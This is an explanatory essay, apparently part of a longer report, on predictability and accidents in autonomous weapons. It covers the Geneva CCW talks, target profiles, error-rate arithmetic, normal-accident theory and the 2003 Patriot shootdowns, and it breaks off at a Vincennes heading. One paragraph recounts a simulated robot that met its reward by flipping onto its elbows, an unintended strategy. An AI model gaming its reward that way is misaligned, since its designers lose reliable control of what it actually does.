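# Predictability, reliability and vulnerability of autonomous weapons in the debate among states

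## What autonomous weapons are and where states discuss their safety

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without intervention by a human operator. Navies have had guns that work this way since about 1980, as a last defence against incoming missiles, but better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) are now widening the range of targets and the places where armed forces can use such weapons. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and much of the discussion concerns safety. An autonomous weapon may strike something its user did not intend to hit, because the system is complex, because conditions differ from those of its tests, or because an enemy exploits a weakness in it. Some governments hold that they can manage these risks through better engineering, testing and existing law, while others want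 new restrictions and prohibitions.

### A munition that searches for radars

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition. This is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which stays over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. Its users launch it into an area they have defined, where it searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks an emitter that matches without anyone confirming the strike. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the Harpy to illustrate the typical case, because people fix the category of target in advance and the machine finds the individual member of it. At launch the users know what kind of object the munition should hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when.

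The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, bases its definition on this gap. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a "target profile" as a generalized description of a type of target, such as the shape, infrared or radar signature, or speed of a kind of military vehicle. After activation, a sensor reading that fits the profile triggers the strike.

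By contrast, a remotely piloted drone has a pilot on the ground who watches a video feed, picks out a particular vehicle and fires at it. Software may steer the aircraft or draw the pilot's attention to notable objects on the screen. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives the latter as an example of AI in an assisting role. Neither function makes the drone an autonomous weapon, since a person still chooses what to hit. Autonomous weapons do not need AI. Matching radar pulses against a library is old technology, and the ICRC counts even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

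Many governments define autonomous weapons more narrowly. Sari reports that delegations in Geneva widely exclude mines, partly because other rules already cover them. He adds that a mine reacts to whatever touches it and does not choose between possible targets. In 2018 the United Kingdom took an even narrower view and excluded the Phalanx, an American radar-guided naval gun. The Phalanx searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement, but the United Kingdom argued that it detects targets by parameters its controller has set and does not select them.

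Autonomous weapons are mostly used in narrow ways today. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that the older defensive systems are close to their operators and respond to simple profiles, so an operator has a fair chance of understanding what might trigger them. The most frequently cited claim of more advanced use comes from a UN panel of experts, which reported that forces in Libya used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating troops in March 2020 and credited the weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari argues that, even at face value, the panel's account does not establish that the munition carried out the entire process of developing,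 checking and approving targets on board.

### Written rules and learned recognisers

The recogniser is the part of such a weapon that turns sensor readings into a match or no match. Engineers can write its rules by hand. For example, a rule might count an emitter as radar type A if its carrier frequency and the interval between its pulses fall within set ranges. Anyone with the file can read these rules, work out which signals satisfy them, and establish afterwards which rule applied. Hand-written rules work much less well for a camouflaged truck half hidden by trees, because it is hard to write down what all pictures of such trucks have in common. With machine learning, engineers instead collect N images x₁ to x_N, each with a label y that gives the right answer, and choose a function f(x; θ), where θ is a large set of adjustable numbers, often millions. Training searches for values of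 θ that make the average error, (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), small, where L measures how far the output for an image is from its label. In use, the system counts an output above some threshold as a match. The designers control the examples, the form of the function and the threshold, but no one has written down the conditions under which something counts as a truck, so they find out how the recogniser behaves mainly by running it.

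Engineers commonly freeze a system's parameters θ before fielding it. They could also let θ keep changing during use, which especially worries the ICRC because the weapon might then apply force in circumstances its user had not foreseen.

### The law that governs an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but states agree that it applies to them. Most of the argument concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant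 care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, to keep incidental harm low, and to call off an attack that proves unlawful. All three rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also regards them as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

People must carry out these duties, but autonomous weapons make it hard to say when. In the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify targets applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it before the system has found that object. On either reading, the commander depends on knowing how the weapon will behave later, when it is out of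 reach.

The size of the burden depends on the target. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine with one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but civilians flee in trucks of the same shape as those the second is meant to hit. A submarine also remains a military objective because of its nature, while a requisitioned truck is one only while soldiers use it.

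### The Convention, its Group and the rule of consensus

States discuss these issues mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty has protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its parties could add one on autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, as Olivia Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). One government can therefore block a text by objecting to it, even if all the others support it.

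In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Annual meetings began in 2014. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, explains that the parties turned these meetings into a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, in 2017, and that it too adopts its reports by consensus. Government delegations negotiate in the group, while the ICRC, UN bodies, academics and campaign groups also contribute.

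The Group's first substantial product was a set of guiding principles in 2019. In them, states affirmed that humanitarian law applies and agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", a phrase the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work quotes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The Group's report of May 2023 was more practical. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, to train operators, and not to deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

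In November 2023 the parties gave the Group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether that instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, introduced a draft called the "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. By November 2024 the Group had provisionally agreed on how to characterize the weapons. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70. In den Bosch later told the parties, at a preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the formal meetings had taken up 30 days over the three years.

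The official adoption date of the Group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) places the end of the session in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report contains the 2026 elements, which are non-binding and cover the characterization of the weapons, the law that applies, human judgement and control, measures against risk, and accountability. The Group recommended that the Review Conference of November 2026 endorse them and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

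Governments reached consensus in the last two days by dropping a paragraph and accepting wording that they did not all read the same way. In den Bosch withdrew the draft paragraph, which covered manufacturing and other matters, on 3 September. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but let the text go forward. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that it took the word "must" in the text only to restate whatever obligations each state already had.

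### What counts as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25

The same is true of the definition. Paragraph 25 of the September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

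Before the adoption, Robert in den Bosch recorded how the Group understood these words. The United Nations transcript was produced by speech recognition, so its wording is approximate. A system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It is covered if the people who plan or carry out an attack supply only a category of target and the system determines which members of that category to engage. It is not covered if those people have themselves determined the specific target, or a specific group such as one formation of vehicles they have identified. The Harpy is therefore covered, and a missile that homes in on one radar chosen beforehand is not.

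Sari thinks the wording still leaves open what the definition covers, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts required a tighter link between the parts. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination", and that of 5 June 2026 to "functionally integrated technological components". Sari reads these phrases as excluding equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a military network, one sensor may detect a candidate target, a second may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and the next attack may use different sensors and a different launcher. The parts that make up the weapon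 system then change from case to case, and it may not be possible to identify them in advance.

Taken literally, the word "capable" broadens the definition further, because it could cover a sensor or a piece of software merely because it might help select a target. States might then have to put such equipment through the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. Sari finds it unclear whether the Group intended this. In den Bosch answered that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms that delegations understood differently. The concern matters little for a Harpy, which carries its sensor, library and warhead in one airframe, but much more for networks, where engineers must decide where a system ends before they can test it.

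### Safety, morality and blame

Public debate about autonomous weapons often mixes several questions. The safety question is whether a weapon will do what its user intended, and whether anybody can know that beforehand. The moral objection is that machines should not kill people at all, even if they never make a mistake. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called these weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018, and ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the Red Cross pressed the moral case again in August 2026. A naval gun meant to fire only at missiles raises little moral objection of this kind, but it is still a safety risk because it could shoot down a passing airliner.

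When a strike goes wrong, lawyers can disagree about whether the commander, the manufacturer or the state is responsible, even when engineers know exactly what failed. The ICRC left accountability and ethics out of its 2026 paper to treat them separately. Accountability is still related to predictability, because it is harder to hold a commander responsible for an outcome that no one could have foreseen. The ICRC (2021) traced its humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting what these weapons do.

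Safety here means avoiding unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The ICRC argues that these are more likely in war than peacetime experience would suggest, because the enemy is trying to deceive, jam or hack the system while it operates. How likely they are, and how well anyone can judge this beforehand, depends on the weapon's predictability, complexity, reliability, brittleness and vulnerability, and on the traceability and explainability of its outputs.

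## Predictability of a system, of its actions and of its effects

Predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate a weapon's behaviour and its effects before they use it. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel (2020) describes the general demand that a system should behave as people expect, and for reasons they can understand. These expectations may concern the weapon's general performance, a particular action, or the consequences of using it in a particular place, and a weapon can fully meet one of them but fail another.

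### Performance, actions and effects

Consistent performance means that a system works as well in use as it did in tests and on earlier missions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) calls this reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, and treats it as a narrower idea than predictability. An unreliable system can still be predictable. For example, if a commander knows that one in five munitions of a certain type fails to explode, the commander can plan for the failures.

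Predicting a system's actions means knowing what it will do in a given situation. The closest term in the ICRC's paper is predictability "in a narrow sense", which means knowing the process by which the system carries out a task. Predictability "in a broad sense" means knowing what effects activating the weapon will have in particular circumstances. This also requires the user to know which situations the weapon will encounter.

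A formula makes the difference clearer. Let s be a situation the weapon may meet, such as a tank on an empty road or a radar beside a school. Let P(s) be the probability of meeting it in a given area and period, P(a|s) the probability that the weapon then takes action a, and P(e|a,s) the probability that this action has effect e. The probability of the effect is then

P(e) = Σ P(s) · P(a|s) · P(e|a,s),

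where the sum runs over all situations and actions. Engineers can study P(a|s) by examining the design and running tests. P(s) depends on where civilians and enemy forces happen to be, so even complete knowledge of the machine leaves it open.

A system's actions can become less predictable while the result becomes more predictable. The ICRC contrasts a robot that follows a prescribed route with one that receives only a destination and plans its own route. The second robot is more likely to arrive if a road is blocked, but nobody can say exactly where it will be at a given minute, and if it is armed, its route may matter as much as its arrival.

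### A landmine and a ship's gun

An anti-personnel landmine is a simple weapon. It may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, so it performs consistently and its action is predictable, but the soldiers who lay it do not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC attributes the indiscriminate effects of these mines to this unpredictability, and those effects led states to ban them by treaty in 1997. A more reliable fuse would not have helped, because it would also make the mine more certain to kill a child who stepped on it.

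The Phalanx is a gun that defends ships. According to the ICRC, the software in air defence systems of this general kind fires the weapon if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a specific trajectory. Like the soldiers who laid the mine, the crew do not know which particular target will set off the weapon, or when. But over open sea, few things other than a missile approach a ship in that way, so the crew can be fairly confident about the kind of object the gun will hit.

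Not knowing which object will trigger the weapon is therefore a much more serious problem for the mine than for the gun. Safety depends on whether the user would be willing to hit everything that might plausibly trigger the weapon. A user can sometimes know this without knowing which object will trigger it. The ICRC's paper on humanitarian law makes the related point that users can assess all the possible strikes in advance only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

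If the ship sails into a strait below a busy air route, the gun works as before, but its effects become harder to predict. A crew member who can stop the gun only partly reduces the danger. The ICRC points out that supervisors need to know how a system will behave to judge when to intervene. It also reports that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

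Predictability therefore depends on more than the weapon itself. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, concludes that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it varies with the environment and with people's capacity to understand the system. An engineer who helped build a recognition system may foresee an error that would surprise an operator with two weeks of training. A manufacturer can't give a weapon a single predictability score that holds for every user and every battlefield.

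### The dispute over effects in the 2026 draft

Delegations in Geneva disagreed over which kind of predictability to ask for. In the week of 31 August 2026, the Group discussed paragraph 40(c) of the draft of 5 June, as amended by the Chair's additional suggestions of early August. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, had extended the wording on predictability from the weapons' operation to their effects and dropped the qualifier "adequate". Pakistan explained that a system is predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently.

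Israel was willing to accept that the weapons should identify, select and engage targets in a "sufficiently" predictable and reliable manner. It wanted to delete the paragraph's reference to effects, which it thought might suggest more certainty than humanitarian law requires. The ICRC wanted the paragraph to cover both how the weapons function and what effects they have. Russia objected that it was still unclear what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions.

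Israel's proposal matters because a landmine could pass a test of predictable functioning. If the paragraph dealt only with functioning, the control of effects would have to come from elsewhere in the text, such as the paragraph against using weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Israel accepted the core of that paragraph too, but wanted to delete the word "anticipated".

Turkey asked the Chair to restore "adequately", arguing that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems. France and India were also open to such a qualifier. It makes sense to treat predictability as a matter of degree, but "adequately" leaves the required degree undefined. More uncertainty may be tolerable around a ship at sea than on the edge of a city.

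### Where the uncertainty comes from

The time between activation and strike is one source of uncertainty, because the facts that justified using a weapon may change even if the weapon works perfectly. A requisitioned truck may go back to carrying civilians, and a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC adds that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one preparing to shoulder a weapon to a sensor. The longer the gap, the more of these changes the user has to foresee when activating the weapon.

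Some surroundings also change less than others. The ICRC considers airspace and the undersea environment generally simpler than land, and gives this as one reason why aircraft autopilots are easier to make predictable than self-driving cars. Engineers can respond to a more varied environment by making a system more adaptable, but the added software may make its actions harder to foresee. Hand-written rules fix what a system does with a given input, but its actions can still be hard to foresee because the rules do not determine which inputs it will receive.

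Another source of unpredictability is a target profile that is broader than the intended target. A commander may intend to hit enemy troop carriers, but the weapon responds to any sensor reading that fits the description of one. The description also covers some readings from civilian vehicles and misses some troop carriers. Narrowing it reduces wrong matches but usually makes the weapon miss more real targets. The British advocacy organisation Article 36 has argued that both the definition and the regulation of these weapons should be built around target profiles. Its *Target profiles* (2020) focuses on the process by which a weapon applies force, since the physical form of these systems may vary widely. That focus also helps with predictability, because a user who knows the profile can at least ask what else in the area would fit it.

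The user of a recogniser produced by machine learning may not be able to predict its outputs, because there is no written rule to consult and the system gives no reasons for them. Engineers can test it on thousands of pictures and still be surprised by its response to the next one. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* compares two errors. If tests have shown that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

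A system that learns can also satisfy its designers' instructions in a way they did not imagine. In reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a numerical reward, and it learns by trial and error to increase that reward. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. It flipped onto its back and moved along on its elbows, which reduced the contact to zero. The designers could have predicted the score but not how the robot would achieve it. This is harmless in a simulation, where engineers can correct the reward and start again, but an unexpected strategy in a weapon would be dangerous if it appeared only after fielding.

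### Learning after activation

A recogniser with frozen parameters is opaque but repeatable. If engineers feed it exactly the same data twice, they normally get the same output, so they can reproduce an error to study it. Turkey's phrase "learning systems" could cover both this kind of recogniser, which finished training before deployment, and one that keeps learning in use, which is considerably harder to predict.

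Suppose that a recogniser f(x; θ) leaves the factory with parameters θ₀ and adjusts them after each new image. A common form of update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(f(xₜ; θₜ), yₜ),

where xₜ is the latest image, yₜ the answer the system treats as correct, L the error, ∇L the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η the size of the step. The engineers tested f(x; θ₀). After n updates the weapon uses f(x; θₙ), and θₙ depends on everything it has met since launch. Two munitions that were identical on the ground may respond differently to the same truck an hour later. To predict the action, the user would now have to predict the whole sequence of images that came before it.

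It is also unclear where the correct answers would come from. People label the images during training, but nobody does this above a battlefield. Engineers might let the system treat its own confident outputs as correct. If it then matched a farm truck with a canvas cover to the profile of a military truck, the update would make the same mistake more likely the next time. An enemy could try to encourage such mistakes, but they can also arise by chance.

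Freezing the parameters before fielding avoids the problem. The ICRC reports that combining training with deployment leads to more errors and failures, and gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that quickly began to express extremist views. Learning during a mission leaves no time to test the changed system, but armed forces can still improve a weapon between missions by collecting data, retraining the recogniser at a base, freezing it again and testing the new version before using it.

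Some changes during use, however, are less worrying than others. Radars have long adjusted their detection thresholds to the level of background noise, but they use a fixed formula, so engineers can work out in advance how far the threshold will move. A system that can change its own criteria for identifying targets offers no such assurance. Engineers could limit how far its parameters may move, or confine learning to functions such as navigation. Each restriction would reduce what the user has to foresee.

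### How area and time change the risk

The following example is an illustration with invented figures. A loitering weapon searches for military vehicles. It meets civilian vehicles at a rate of 0.5 per square kilometre per hour, and its recogniser wrongly matches 1% of those it meets. If the weapon covers an area of A square kilometres for T hours, it will meet about N = 0.5 × A × T civilian vehicles. The chance of at least one wrong match is

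1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴺ,

provided that the encounters are independent, so that an error on one vehicle makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely.

| | Small mission | Large mission |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 km² | 100 km² |
| Duration | 0.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Civilian vehicles met | 1 | 500 |
| Expected wrong matches | 0.01 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one wrong match | about 1% | about 99% |

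Both missions use the same recogniser and differ only in area and time, yet a wrong match is improbable in the small mission and almost certain in the large one. This is why the ICRC expects limits on area and duration to make a weapon's effects more predictable. States have also discussed such limits as a possible rule. Halving the recogniser's error rate would still leave about a 92% chance of at least one wrong match in the large mission. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a recogniser that errs on about one civilian vehicle in 50,000.

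The figures are for wrong matches, not deaths. A munition with a single warhead can strike only once, and may hit a real target before it reaches the civilian vehicles, whereas a gun or a swarm could act on many matches. The risk from small missions also grows with their number. Five hundred of them would encounter as many civilian vehicles as the large one and produce the same five expected wrong matches. Their advantage is that someone can check the area again before each launch, notice a column of refugees, and stop the launches after the first error.

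The assumption that errors are independent also matters, and it may well be false. Vehicles of the same model look alike, and glare or dust affects all of them at once. Suppose, as an extreme case, that local conditions make the recogniser match every civilian vehicle in one large mission out of a hundred and none in the other ninety-nine. The average error rate is still 1%. The chance of any wrong match in a large mission falls from 99% with independent errors to 1%, but the one bad mission produces about 500 wrong matches. A commander who knew only the average rate could not tell whether a weapon's errors were independent or concentrated in this way.

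### Human soldiers and ordinary weapons

Soldiers and ordinary weapons are unpredictable too, so people who reject autonomous weapons for being unpredictable need to explain why they accept a soldier with a rifle. Frightened or exhausted people shoot at the wrong target, and an officer who sends a platoon into a village cannot say in advance whom the soldiers will shoot. At the September session, Israel argued that the unexpected often happens in battle and that it would be unrealistic to make lawful use depend on anticipating a weapon's effects. Turkey warned that the paragraph, read literally, might demand a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, "human operated or otherwise".

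Participants in these talks have long compared autonomous weapons with existing ones. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) asked whether and when autonomous weapons are inherently more hazardous, and noted that engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability. In UNIDIR's announcement of a later report on data problems, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail but that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This seems too sweeping for a naval gun that follows a simple rule in an empty sea, but it is more plausible for a system that has learned to recognise targets and searches a large inhabited area.

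The errors of ordinary weapons mostly fall around an aim point that somebody has chosen. Gunners know roughly how widely artillery shells scatter, and they can check what lies within that distance of the aim point. A guided bomb may stray much further if the enemy interferes with its satellite signal, so the ICRC wants users to understand the bomb's guidance too. The user of an autonomous weapon has no aim point around which to look for civilians. The weapon may mistake a vehicle for a target anywhere in the search area and hit it very accurately.

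The comparison with soldiers depends on the scale of the errors and how correlated they are. Thirty soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and nerve. If one of them mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, another may notice the markings and shout a warning. A thousand munitions with the same fixed parameters have the same blind spots, and similar conditions may lead them all into the same error within minutes. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines of equal average accuracy could therefore make errors on fewer days but many more errors on those days, as in the example of the 500 wrong matches.

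Machines also make errors that people do not expect. The ICRC explains that image recognition systems do not understand meaning or context and so make mistakes "that a human never would". An experienced sergeant knows roughly when soldiers become dangerous, such as at night, after a comrade's death or at the end of a long patrol. This knowledge does little to help the sergeant predict when a system will mistake an arrangement of radiators for a group of people.

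This reply has limits, because human errors can be correlated too. A false intelligence report or an unlawful order can mislead a whole unit, and the ICRC itself lists stress, fatigue and a limited attention span among the weaknesses of human control. Engineers who find an error shared by a thousand munitions can also correct it in all of them faster than an army can be retrained. That advantage depends on someone noticing the error early and on the correction not introducing another.

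The objection that soldiers are also unpredictable succeeds against a demand for absolute predictability, which no weapon or soldier could meet. It does not show that unpredictability is equally dangerous in soldiers and in autonomous weapons, and comparing average error rates would not settle that question. An army could show the same recorded scenes to several soldiers and to the weapon's recognition system, and count how often each was wrong. It would also need to count how often several soldiers misjudged the same scene, because when soldiers disagree, one has a chance to stop another.

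## Complexity and accidents in systems of people and machines

A test that showed the same recorded scenes to soldiers and to a recognition system would measure how often each misidentifies a target. The test would miss accidents in which people, software and equipment each do their job but the combination still kills someone. By one account, an American pilot died in 2003 because a commander ordered crews to make their launchers ready, meaning only that they should prepare, and the software treated a ready launcher as permission to fire.

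Engineers call a system complex if it has so many interacting parts and states that nobody can list or test all the combinations. A system of n parts with k possible states each has kⁿ joint states. Ten parts with five states each have almost ten million combinations, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers cannot test them all to find the dangerous ones.

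### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Interaction is complex if parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight if one failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff who discover that two exams clash usually have days to move one of them. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

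*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this theory to weapons. Its textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water flowed, and a repair tag on the control panel hid the light that would have revealed this. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. In a control room with some 2,000 alarms, the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

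Engineers could have prevented any one of these ordinary faults, but they had not foreseen the combination. Adding safeguards also adds parts that can interact. Here, a third of the water in the core escaped through the relief valve, which was itself a safety device.

The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of any technology that carries some risk. Over enough uses, an accident becomes almost certain, as wrong matches do on a large mission. Governments need to know how large the risk is on each use. Perrow's theory is more troubling here, because an estimate of that risk covers only the combinations of failures that somebody has thought of.

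### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers study organisations that have run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, draws on this work in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He cites Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who call these "high-reliability organizations" and count air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among them. People in these organisations stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong, and catch small errors before they grow. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, adds that these organisations defer to expertise, learn from failures, and shift authority between the centre and the people on the spot as needed. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous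 weapons.

The safety record of aircraft carriers and submarines is evidence against reading Perrow to mean that complex technology must fail often. It is less clear that their way of avoiding accidents would work for autonomous weapons. A carrier's deck crew prevents accidents because many people can see that something looks wrong and stop the work. No crew watches over a munition that searches alone for two hours, so human wariness can help prevent accidents only before launch.

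Even the model organisations have accidents. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) covers the inquiries into an American carrier's recent deployment to the Middle East, during which it lost three fighter jets and collided with a merchant ship. One of the jets fell off the flight deck while the ship was manoeuvring to avoid a ballistic missile, and according to Task & Purpose the investigators partly blamed poor communication among the crew. One deployment does not cancel decades of good results, but an autonomous weapon would have to be safe in combat conditions like these.

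*Machine Failing* argues that both theories view weapons that depend heavily on software too narrowly, and looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy weapons and develop their software. The Patriot, an American air defence system, illustrates what this approach can add.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high level of automation was reasonable for Safeguard, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies advised against using the automatic mode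 to engage aircraft, but the Army came to rely on that mode after the Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which reconstructed the following steps.

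1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, whether or not Iraq had them.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an encrypted radio query, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. No reply came. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display.
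4. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. People made the decision to fire, but they had little to base it on except the machine's classification, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the conclusion of US Central Command, which ran the war, that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement.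 The accident therefore fits Perrow's account well, since it could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

### Two accounts of the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or did not remember under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

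Central Command found instead that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how so many people mistook an aircraft for something much faster. Hawley's version does not raise that question because it begins with a false track, but he had warned the Army about the automatic mode since 1992 and so had an interest in being proved right. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the Pentagon, conceded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

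If Hawley is right, engineers should make the firing mode impossible to overlook and separate preparing to fire from firing. If Central Command is right, independent evidence is more urgent, because three groups of people agreed on the same wrong identification.

The Defense Science Board also drew attention to the number of friendly aircraft. The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Two of the system's 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft, but this was fewer than one error for every 20,000 flights. A weapon can have a very low error rate and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its engagements if almost everything it might hit is friendly. The Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It recommended giving operators more control, which would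 require new software, displays and training.

Scharre argues that, despite the two shootdowns, people were a safeguard against something worse, because commanders could halt the system once they saw that it was not working as it should. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew authority to fire from the batteries, which launched no more missiles in that campaign.

### The Vincennes

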